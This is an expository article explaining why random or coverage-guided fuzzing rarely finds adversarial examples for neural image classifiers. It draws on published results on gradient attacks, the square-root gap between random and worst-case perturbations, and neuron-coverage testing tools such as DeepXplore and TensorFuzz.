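# Why fuzzing does not test the adversarial robustness of neural classifiers, and how that robustness should be evaluated

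## What do fuzzing and adversarial robustness testing look for?

Fuzzing is a method of testing software. A program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, usually by making random changes to a few valid ones, runs the software on each, and records the inputs that make the software fail. Adversarial robustness concerns classifiers, which are programs that have learned from examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier is adversarially robust if no small change to an input, however carefully chosen, makes it give a wrong label.

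Fuzzing and adversarial robustness testing both start from an ordinary input, alter it and watch for a failure. But they differ in what counts as a failure and how they search for one, which is part of why a tool for fuzzing image decoders mostly can't measure the robustness of an image classifier.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began as an assignment in a graduate operating systems class that Barton Miller taught at the University of Wisconsin in autumn 1988. The idea came from a rainstorm that caused noise on a dial-up line. The noise added stray characters to what the user typed, and those characters crashed ordinary Unix programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of random characters to 88 utility programs across seven versions of Unix. They crashed or hung between 24% and 33% of the programs on each system they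 tested in full.

Their oracle, the testers' term for a rule that decides whether a program has failed, was very coarse. A run counted as a failure if the program crashed or looped forever, and as a success if it ended normally, whatever it had printed.

Purely random input rarely gets deep into a program, because most of it fails the first validity check. Modern fuzzers therefore use feedback. The best known is AFL (american fuzzy lop), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, and libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, works on the same principle. The procedure, coverage-guided fuzzing, goes roughly like this:

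1. **Seed.** The tester supplies some sample inputs, for example a few small PNG files for an image library. These form the initial corpus.
2. **Mutation.** The fuzzer takes an input from the corpus and changes it. It flips bits, adds small integers, deletes blocks or splices two files together.
3. **Execution.** The fuzzer runs the program on the mutated input. The compiler has already inserted a few instructions at each branch point, and these record which way the run went.
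4. **Coverage check.** If the run reached code, or made a jump between two pieces of code, that no earlier input had produced, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the corpus. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. **Oracle.** If the program crashed or ran past a time limit, the fuzzer saves the input for the developers. Then it goes back to step 2.

Step 4 accounts for most of fuzzing's efficiency, as a toy program in the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer* shows. The program crashes only if its input begins with "HI!", which it checks one character at a time in three nested if-statements. Guessing three-byte strings at random would take about 17 million tries on average. In the documentation's sample run, libFuzzer starts with no initial inputs, keeps new inputs at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 because each reaches new code, and logs the crash just after run 1,832. Keeping these inputs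 lets it find the three characters one at a time instead of all at once.

The effect also appears in real programs. *Technical Details*, an old design note hosted by AFL's successor, AFL++, compares fuzzing strategies on GNU patch, which applies edits to text files. Each strategy started from a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks of code. Blind mutation reached 228 blocks, while mutation guided by AFL's feedback reached 1,765 in a comparable number of cycles.

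Google has run the fuzzing loop on an industrial scale since 2016 through OSS-Fuzz, a free service for open-source projects. By default, it rebuilds each project once a day, fuzzes it on a distributed system and reports each crash to the developers. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of projects at 1,320 as of August 2025. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025.

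### Why the loop suits ordinary programs

Some of this success comes from using crashes as the oracle. A program should never crash, whatever its input, so the tester needs no specification or list of right answers. A developer can also confirm a crash by rerunning the saved input. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) describe the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz as near zero, and contrast OSS-Fuzz with AI code scanners that flood maintainers with mistaken reports.

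A fuzzer measures progress by the branches an input takes. It can detect when an input gets past one more check than its parent, and that input is usually a better starting point. Fuzzing works poorly when branches don't reveal progress. For example, a nearly correct checksum takes the same branch as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer can't detect that it is getting closer. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, warns that the tool makes limited headway against formats wrapped in checksums or encryption, and advises testers to comment out those checks.

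The targets also tend to be large. tsort, one of the Unix programs that Miller and his students crashed, copied words from its input into 50-character buffers without limiting their length. Any longer word overran the buffer, so infinitely many inputs could trigger the bug. Fuzzers hit the same bug so often that AFL groups duplicate crashes by comparing the paths the program took.

The crash oracle misses every error that leaves the program running. Palo Alto Networks ran an AI system over the source code of 3,915 open-source projects in 2026 and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), only 8% of them fell into the categories that fuzzers handle well. Most of the rest were flaws such as broken access control, where the program does the wrong thing without any visible fault. A classifier that labels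 a cat as a truck makes the same type of error, because it returns a wrong answer without crashing. The 8% share comes from the vendor's own classification of its findings, so it is weak evidence about software in general.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier receives an image as a list x of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, n is 3,072. A neural network multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats these steps through many layers. The final layer outputs one score per class, Z₁(x), Z₂(x) and so on. These scores are called logits, and the predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest one.

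The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ). The usual loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is −log p_y, where y is the true class. It is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight. Holding the weights fixed and calculating how the loss changes with each pixel value instead gives the input gradient, a list of n numbers. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the loss and how much difference a tiny change would make. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. There is no comparable gradient for finding crashes, because a run that doesn't crash doesn't show which small changes to the input would bring the program closer to crashing.

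Now take an image x with true label y that the classifier gets right. An image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example for x if it meets three conditions:

- C(x′) ≠ y, so the classifier now gets it wrong;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within a stated limit, the perturbation budget;
- every value in x′ still lies between 0 and 1, so x′ is a valid image.

Some attacks aim for a particular wrong label t, in which case C(x′) = t replaces the first condition.

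The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A common L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can shift one value by half its range or every value by about 2.3 steps. Neither norm is a very good model of what people notice in a picture, but researchers use them because they are exact and easy to compute with.

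Two groups brought such inputs to wide attention in 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to alter malicious PDF files so that learned malware detectors passed them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues worked with image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), restate Szegedy's problem as a search for the nearest image with a chosen wrong label:

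minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² subject to C(x′) = t and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

This is very hard to solve directly, so Szegedy's group combined the distance and the loss for label t into one sum, c·‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′). They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and searched for the constant c that gave the closest adversarial image.

The images it found were close to the originals, with an average distortion as low as 0.062 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*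 (2018), Szegedy's group also noticed that sampling random points around an image was an inefficient way to find these examples, so they turned to optimisation.

### An oracle that compares two inputs

Nobody has labelled x′, so the tester gives it the correct label of x, assuming that so small a change cannot turn a cat into anything else. The oracle is therefore relational. It flags a failure when the classifier labels x correctly but gives x′ a different label. The oracle is reliable only if the assumption holds. If ε is large enough for someone to paint a dog over the cat, a different label for x′ may be correct.

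Fuzzers can use relational oracles. Zalewski recommends fuzzers for finding errors that don't cause a crash, such as two arithmetic libraries giving different answers to the same input, or a compressor whose output doesn't decompress to the original. The tester adds a check that aborts the program when the relation fails, and the fuzzer records this as a crash. A check that aborts when a classifier's label changes within the budget would take a few lines of code. Fuzzers can also generate suitable mutations: *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), a coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks, has a setting that adds random noise to an image while keeping the total change from the original seed within a chosen L∞ limit.

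Fuzzing fails to measure robustness because of its search, not its oracle. Adversarial examples are extremely rare among random changes of the permitted size, and a network runs nearly the same code for every image, so branch coverage doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to one.

### The worst change and the average change

Robustness at a single image comes down to one number. Let m(x) be the margin, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right. The classifier is robust at x, for budget ε, if

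min m(x + δ) > 0, with the minimum over every δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ is a valid image.

Adding random noise and counting mistakes estimates the probability that m(x + δ) > 0 when δ comes from some random distribution, not the minimum of m(x + δ). This probability can be 99.9999% while the minimum is well below zero, because the noise may seldom land in a small region of changes that make m negative. An attacker who can find that region can exploit it however small it is.

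The average is a good measure when the concern is something like rain on a camera lens. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur or signal distortion, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate ones. A high score for corruption robustness is weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

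Because the changes are deliberate, the tester has to specify a threat model, which defines what the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, how many times the attacker may query the classifier, and what counts as success. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model and hopes that the results carry over. A robustness figure without a threat model has no definite meaning, since the same classifier may stay accurate under attack at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and misclassify most inputs at 8/255.

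### What a failed search is worth

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change that the budget allows. Nobody can try every change, so a tester runs an attack and counts the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

Suppose a classifier gets 9,400 of 10,000 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 54%. Each of the 4,000 successes is conclusive because anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget, run the classifier on it once and see the wrong label. The classifier may really be robust on some of the other 5,400 images, but on others the attack may have stopped too early or gone in the wrong direction. If a better attack breaks 900 more, the figure drops to 45%, even though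 the classifier hasn't changed. No valid attack can push the figure below the true value, because it can't find an adversarial example where none exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

Software testers live with the same asymmetry. Miller and his students wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. Bugs do survive long periods under OSS-Fuzz: Kato and colleagues cite a median of 324 days from the introduction of a bug to its fix, with only about two days of that coming after detection. (Some of the wait may predate the fuzzing, since *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) found that a substantial number of bugs were already there when projects joined.)

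The asymmetry does more damage in robustness testing because of what people report. Fuzzing produces a list of crashes to fix, and a bad fuzzer produces a shorter list. Robust accuracy counts the inputs on which the attack failed, so a bad attack produces a higher score. A researcher who hopes a new defence works can't easily tell from the score alone that the attack was bad.

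## Why do random changes almost never find an adversarial example?

Nearly every image can have adversarial examples close to it, yet so few of the permitted changes produce one that random sampling almost never finds any. This happens because an image contains so many values, as even a linear classifier shows.

### A linear example

Suppose the margin, the true class's lead over its nearest rival, is a weighted sum of the n input values plus a constant. A change δ then shifts the margin by

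w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Let n be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image. Every weight is +1 or −1, the margin at the image is 20, and the budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. (Assume also that no pixel value is close enough to 0 or 1 for those limits to matter.)

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. If each value moves by a, all 3,072 changes reduce the margin, which falls by 3,072a. It reaches zero at a = 20/3,072, which is about 1.7/255, or a fifth of the budget. The weights of a linear classifier are its gradient, so the gradient's sign determines the direction of each change. The attacks FGSM and PGD build on this step.

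Now let a fuzzer toss a coin for each value and move it up or down by the full 8/255. About half the terms raise the margin and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The fuzzer succeeds only if the sum is −20 or lower, which is 11.5 standard deviations out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, gives

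P(shift ≤ −20) ≤ exp(−20² / (2 × 3,072 × (8/255)²)) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²⁹.

At a billion tries per second, a fuzzer would take, on average, more than a hundred times the age of the universe to find one adversarial example. Success is even less likely with milder noise. If the fuzzer draws each change uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, the standard deviation drops to 1.0, and a success would have to be 20 standard deviations from the mean.

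Random changes would find an adversarial example quickly if the fuzzer could read the margin. Suppose it changed one value at a time by 8/255 in a random direction and kept each change that lowered the margin. About half its tries would lower the margin, and 638 of those would take it below zero, so the fuzzer would need roughly 1,300 tries. Coverage-guided fuzzers get past nested checks in the same way, one at a time, but branch coverage carries almost no information about the margin.

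### The square-root gap

In the L2 norm, the argument doesn't depend on equal weights. Let ‖w‖ be the Euclidean length of the list of weights w. The shortest change that removes a margin of m has length m/‖w‖ and points directly opposite to w. A random change of length r is spread over n perpendicular directions, so only about r/√n of it lies along w. Its typical effect on the margin is r‖w‖/√n, which equals m only when the random change is about √n times as long as the shortest one. The factor √n is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks.

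For random signs under an L∞ budget, the corresponding factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by ‖w‖. It equals √n when all the weights have the same size and falls to 1 when the classifier depends on only one pixel value. Random search therefore works well when the attacker has only a few numbers to vary. For example, random search over rotations and shifts, which take three numbers to describe, is a serious attack.

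Real networks aren't linear, so the gap carries over only if the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is fairly flat near the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) linked robustness to random noise with adversarial robustness for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to any classifier whose boundary curves gently enough, and proved that the distance to the boundary along a random direction is then √n times the shortest distance, up to constant factors.

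They also covered partly random searches, in which the attacker picks k random directions and looks for the shortest successful change that combines only those. That change is about √(n/k) times as long as the shortest one overall, where n is the number of input dimensions. When k is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, so an attacker who can optimise within a small random slice of the input space achieves most of what a full attack would.

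To test the formula, Fawzi and his co-authors measured both distances, averaged over 1,000 images, for each of four trained networks: two small ones on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones on ImageNet. The measured ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one for every network and every slice size, down to 1% of the dimensions. Even the smallest of these slices is much larger than a single random direction, for which the theorem's constants are looser and its curvature condition is stricter. Curvature is also hard to estimate in so many dimensions, and the researchers judged it from two-dimensional cross-sections. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives similar bounds for noise drawn uniformly from a box (the L∞ case) and from other shapes, and reports that they accurately predict the behaviour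 of deep networks.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks to be nearly linear at this scale. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied untrained networks with random weights and one output, whose sign is the label. Their argument has three steps:

1. For an input of length √n, the output is with high probability no larger than some constant.
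2. The gradient at that input has at least some constant length, so moving a distance of 1 along it changes the output by a constant amount.
3. The gradient barely changes over any distance much shorter than √n, so the output keeps falling at the same rate as the attacker moves.

A step of constant length therefore flips the sign, and that step is only about 1/√n as long as the input. The proof holds for any network width below exponential in n. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends it to random networks of any fixed depth. The result fails for very deep random networks, because these can compute a nearly constant function, which has no nearby change of label. Neither proof covers trained networks, and the 2021 paper leaves open whether training preserves the near-linearity.

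### Random noise against trained networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of search on the same images in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a small network to tell the two classes apart, with a mean test accuracy of 94%. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 100 step lengths along it, up to an L2 length of 5. This flipped the label of 70% to nearly 100% of the test images, depending on the pair. The shortest successful step had a mean length between 0.35 and 1.47, so many of these attacks exceeded the common L2 budget of 0.5.

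For each image that the gradient step had flipped, they then tried 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that image's gradient step. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so nearly all the changes were about as long as the radius. The table gives the share of these images that at least one of the 2,000 changes flipped, across the 45 pairs.

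| Radius of the noise, in gradient steps | Lowest pair | Median pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.06% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 2.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 29% | 59% |

A single gradient-based change beat 2,000 random changes of the same length on practically every image. Random changes ten times as long flipped the classifier's label on a good share of the images, but usually only a few of the tries on each image succeeded. Sutton and colleagues show a cat that 83 of the 2,000 changes flipped and an aeroplane that only 4 flipped. They also let the noisy pixel values fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1, which gave the noise more freedom than a real test would.

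The 29% is much higher than a flat boundary would predict. At ten times the shortest distance, a random change should have to fall at least 5.5 standard deviations out to succeed, so 2,000 tries should flip about 3 images in 100,000. One likely reason for the gap is that a single gradient direction is a crude attack, so the adversarial change it finds is longer than the shortest one. If the shortest were two-thirds as long as the one found, the same calculation would give about one image in five. Curvature of the boundary may explain some of the rest.

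The gap widens with larger images, as expected. In the journal version of the paper, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on two standard ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. The gradient step flipped 94% and 97% of the correctly classified images. Random noise ten times as long flipped only 2.5% and 1.4% of those.

### The two-ball model

Sutton and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are a small distance 2g apart, so the balls overlap almost entirely. The classifier's boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres.

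In two or three dimensions this classifier would be useless. In thousands of dimensions it is nearly perfect, because almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. A typical point of either class therefore sits about g from the boundary, on the correct side. Nearly every point is correctly classified, and a change slightly longer than g can flip nearly every point. Their Theorem 4 concerns random changes. If the tester draws a change from a ball of radius r, the probability of a wrong label is at most

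Aⁿ × (1 − (g/(1+r))²)^(n/2),

where A measures how unevenly the data fill each ball and equals 1 when they fill it uniformly. For fixed g and r, and with A = 1, the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. If A is even slightly above 1, Aⁿ can swamp the rest, and the journal version puts a stricter condition on the data that replaces Aⁿ with A.

The bound shrinks exponentially with dimension, but it is weak for small images. With A = 1, g = 0.05 and r = 2.5, the noise is 50 times as long as the adversarial distance. The bound is then 0.73 at 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 196,608 dimensions, the size of a 256-by-256 colour image. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation puts the true probabilities at about 15% and 10⁻¹⁶. But 15% is still a high success rate. The square-root gap explains it, since random changes in 3,072 dimensions typically reach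 the boundary at about 55 times the adversarial distance, which is close to the noise length used here. For CIFAR-10, then, the model doesn't show that noise is useless at every size. A simpler theorem in the journal version, about one fixed point near a flat boundary, is more informative at realistic noise lengths. With noise ten times the adversarial distance in 3,072 dimensions, it puts the success probability at no more than about 10⁻⁷ per try.

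The chance that random noise flips a label also depends on the gap g between the classes. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two half-balls that meet along their flat faces, leaving no gap. The chance then stays above a fixed level however large n becomes, because many points lie very close to the boundary. Random testing would quickly expose a classifier like that. It misses the more common kind, where typical images are far enough from the boundary that random noise rarely crosses it, but close enough that an attacker easily can.

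None of this explains why neural networks are fragile. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, point out that even an optimal classifier tolerates much larger random changes than worst-case ones. In their main example, which uses random data and a simple network, the optimal classifier withstands worst-case changes of length about √n, while the network withstands only those of constant length. Each tolerates random changes about √n times longer than its worst-case limit. They attribute the network's weakness to its using only a few of the available features. Even if they are wrong about this, the square-root gap is a reason why random tests miss adversarial examples, and it would remain if networks became much more robust.

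### Errors in noise as a clue to adversarial distance

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this. It argues that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are two signs of the same phenomenon, and that the error rate under noise predicts how far away adversarial examples are.

Add Gaussian noise to an image, with standard deviation σ for each value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a flat boundary, the L2 distance to the nearest error is

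distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. If 1% of the copies go wrong at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. It does affect how long the noise is. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

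The square-root gap also explains why the two findings are compatible. Noise much longer than the budget causes enough errors to estimate how close the boundary is, while noise within the budget causes almost none. In the linear example, the boundary is 0.36 away in L2. A tester who used noise with σ = 0.155, whose typical length is 8.6, would see about 1% errors and could calculate the distance from that rate. With random signs at 8/255, whose length is 1.7, the same tester would see no errors.

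The formula is fairly accurate on real networks. For each test image, Ford et al. found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, most points lay close to the predicted line. Ford et al. also cite a theorem that holds for any model. If the error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, that distance is about 0.23. The theorem does not bound the distance from the original clean image to an error.

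The extrapolation can be far off for a single image. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which puts the boundary at an estimated distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, but an attack that could use any wrong label found "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimate. Even a correct estimate doesn't give the tester an adversarial example within the budget, because the errors found with noise are all far outside it.

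### Training on noisy images

If random noise rarely produces adversarial examples, we shouldn't expect training on noise to remove many of them. Sutton and colleagues retrained nine of their networks with fresh random noise added to every training image. With noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, enough to obscure most of the picture, mean test accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, but the share of correctly classified test images that a gradient step could flip stayed at 90%. Milder noise, between −0.1 and 0.1, hardly changed the accuracy, but the share rose to 94% and the mean length of the successful step fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

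In experiments by Ford and colleagues, training with Gaussian noise did increase the average distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Their study and Sutton's used different networks, noise and attacks, and Sutton's 90% counts any successful step up to length 5, so a moderate gain in robustness might not show up in it. Both studies still suggest that a noise test will overstate the adversarial robustness of a model trained on noise. Ford's team found that noise training mainly improved a model's tolerance of noise, while adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, mainly improved the distance to the boundary. Randomised smoothing does use random noise to prove robustness, but the proof covers a new classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

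### What random testing measures

Let p be the chance that one random change to a given image, drawn from a fixed distribution, produces a wrong label. The probability of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 3/N this is about e⁻³, or 5%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. For a million trials, that bound is about 3 in a million.

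The linear classifier would pass this test, and the statement about p would be true, since its real failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻²⁹. It still has an adversarial example at a fifth of the budget. More trials wouldn't help, because they lower the upper limit on p without showing that p is zero. Sutton and colleagues use "probabilistic stability" for a low p and "deterministic stability" for having no adversarial example within the budget, and note that the first can hide the lack of the second. Probabilistic stability is enough against accidental changes such as sensor noise, provided the test noise resembles the real noise, but not against an attacker.

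When the failure probability itself matters but is too small to estimate by plain sampling, multilevel splitting can estimate it. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies this method to neural networks. The method breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. It starts with random changes and keeps, say, the tenth of them that bring the margin lowest. It copies these, moves the copies at random while rejecting any move that raises the margin above the highest one kept, and again keeps the lowest tenth. If the margin drops below zero after k rounds, the failure probability is roughly 10⁻ᵏ. An event as rare as the one in the linear example would take about 29 rounds, whereas plain sampling would need more than 10²⁸ tries.

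The procedure resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, but it decides which inputs to keep by their margin instead of by branch coverage. When it reaches a negative margin, it also produces adversarial examples, since the surviving changes all give a wrong label. If it stalls first, failures are rare or the random moves were poor at finding them, and the tester can't rule out that an adversarial example exists.

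## Can neuron coverage guide a fuzzer the way code coverage does?

Because a neural network runs almost the same code for every image, fuzzers for networks replace code coverage with measures of which neurons an input activates. These fuzzers find faults that random search misses, including numerical errors. But neuron coverage is a poor guide to adversarial examples, and some of the best-known coverage tools rely on gradients to find inputs that the network mislabels.

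### Why code coverage reveals so little

Odena and Goodfellow point out that the code for a network's matrix multiplications may contain many branches, but that many of these depend on the sizes of the matrices, which stay the same from image to image. Images of a cat and a truck therefore tend to follow the same path through the program.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks, built for tasks ranging from digit recognition to malware detection, and recorded which lines of the network's Python code were executed. The ten inputs covered 100% of the lines in every network. A fuzzer guided by line coverage would find nothing new after those inputs, so it would discard every later mutation and be left guessing at random.

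The activations, the numbers that the neurons output, do vary between images. The most common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. This resembles an if-statement, so a tester could treat each on/off pattern of the neurons as a path through the program and require a test for every pattern. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, dismiss that criterion as intractable. A small digit classifier that Pei's team tested has only 268 neurons, but they allow up to 2²⁶⁸ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰.

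### Measuring coverage on neurons

DeepXplore introduced a much simpler criterion, neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold t. For a set T of test inputs and a network whose neurons form the set N,

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where the bars give the number of members in a set. Pei's team scaled the outputs of each layer to lie between 0 and 1 and set t to 0.75. The ten inputs that had covered all the code then covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the three ImageNet networks. This gives a fuzzer far more to discover. The hope is that activating more neurons will expose more faults, just as running more statements does in a program, and this analogy still motivates newer work such as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via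 Coverage Test* (2025).

Neuron coverage ignores how strongly a neuron fires once it passes the threshold. In 2018, Lei Ma and colleagues proposed DeepGauge, a finer-grained set of criteria. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) give the formulas in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. The tester first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron n on the training data, lowₙ and upₙ. U is the set of neurons whose output exceeds upₙ on at least one test input, and L is the set whose output falls below lowₙ on at least one test input.

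- **k-multisection neuron coverage** splits each neuron's range from lowₙ to upₙ into k equal sections. It is the number of sections that the test inputs reach, summed over all neurons, divided by k × |N|.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** concerns outputs outside the training range, and equals (|U| + |L|) / (2|N|).
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** looks only at the upper end, and equals |U| / |N|.
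- **Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input. A variant counts the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across the layers.

All of these except the last variant treat neurons one at a time. Sun and colleagues instead adapted a rule from avionics software that requires tests to show that each condition independently affects a decision. Their sign-sign coverage applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two inputs cover a pair if each neuron in the pair switches on or off between them and no other neuron in the earlier layer does. Testers can compute most of these measures with DNNCov, a tool that Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) released with *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*.

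Odena and Goodfellow wanted a criterion that was harder to exhaust than neuron coverage and would work with any architecture. Their fuzzer, TensorFuzz, reads a list of activations a(x) from the network, often just the logits or the layer before them. It adds a mutated input x to the corpus if

‖a(x) − a(x′)‖₂ > L for every x′ already in the corpus,

where L is a distance that the tester chooses. (For speed, the program looks up the nearest neighbour only approximately.) If L were zero, nearly every mutation would count as new and the check would filter out almost nothing.

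### New activations are not progress towards an error

A toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that copy them shows the difficulty. It outputs label A if the first neuron's value is larger and label B otherwise. The input (0.51, 0.50) gets label A. With an activation threshold of 0, this input activates both neurons and so achieves 100% neuron coverage by itself. The input (0.50, 0.51) gets label B but activates the same two neurons, so a fuzzer that relied on neuron coverage would not count it as new.

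A finer criterion would detect the change. With 1,000 sections between 0 and 1, the input (0.50, 0.51) reaches new sections of both neurons. But so does (0.52, 0.49), which is further from the boundary than the original. TensorFuzz's distance has the same problem, because both inputs are 0.014 away from the original. These criteria detect a new network state, but they don't distinguish a smaller margin from a larger one.

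In an ordinary program, reaching new code is a sign of progress because it means the input has passed another nested check. A neural network has no equivalent checks. It evaluates all its neurons on every input, and no particular neuron has to fire for the label to change.

Data from Pei and colleagues support the same conclusion. Inputs from DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial ones, so adversarial inputs covered only slightly more of the network than random test inputs did. Pei's team saw this as a weakness of adversarial testing, since it leaves much of the network unexplored. It is also a reason to doubt that searching for rarely used neurons will find adversarial examples, because networks misclassify these examples while using roughly the normal range of neurons.

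### Deciding what counts as a failure

A fuzzer uses coverage only to choose which inputs to keep. The tester still needs an oracle, and the two common ones are disagreement between models and transformations that should preserve the label.

DeepXplore uses disagreement. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an input x to which they all give the same label c. It picks one network j at random and changes x by gradient ascent to increase

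Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × out(n, x).

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c, the sum runs over all networks except j, and n is a neuron that no test has yet covered. The first two terms push network j away from label c while keeping the other networks on it. The last term raises neuron coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The search ends when network j gives a different label from the rest.

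Comparing the outputs of several networks needs no human labelling, and it finds errors quickly. Starting from 2,000 seed images, DeepXplore produced between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of the three ImageNet networks, although it could only brighten or darken the whole picture. But the search follows gradients, so its success is little evidence of how well random mutation would work. DeepXplore also didn't restrict itself to small perturbations, so a disagreement needn't be an adversarial example in the sense used for robustness. The comparison also misses any mistake that all the networks make, and adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

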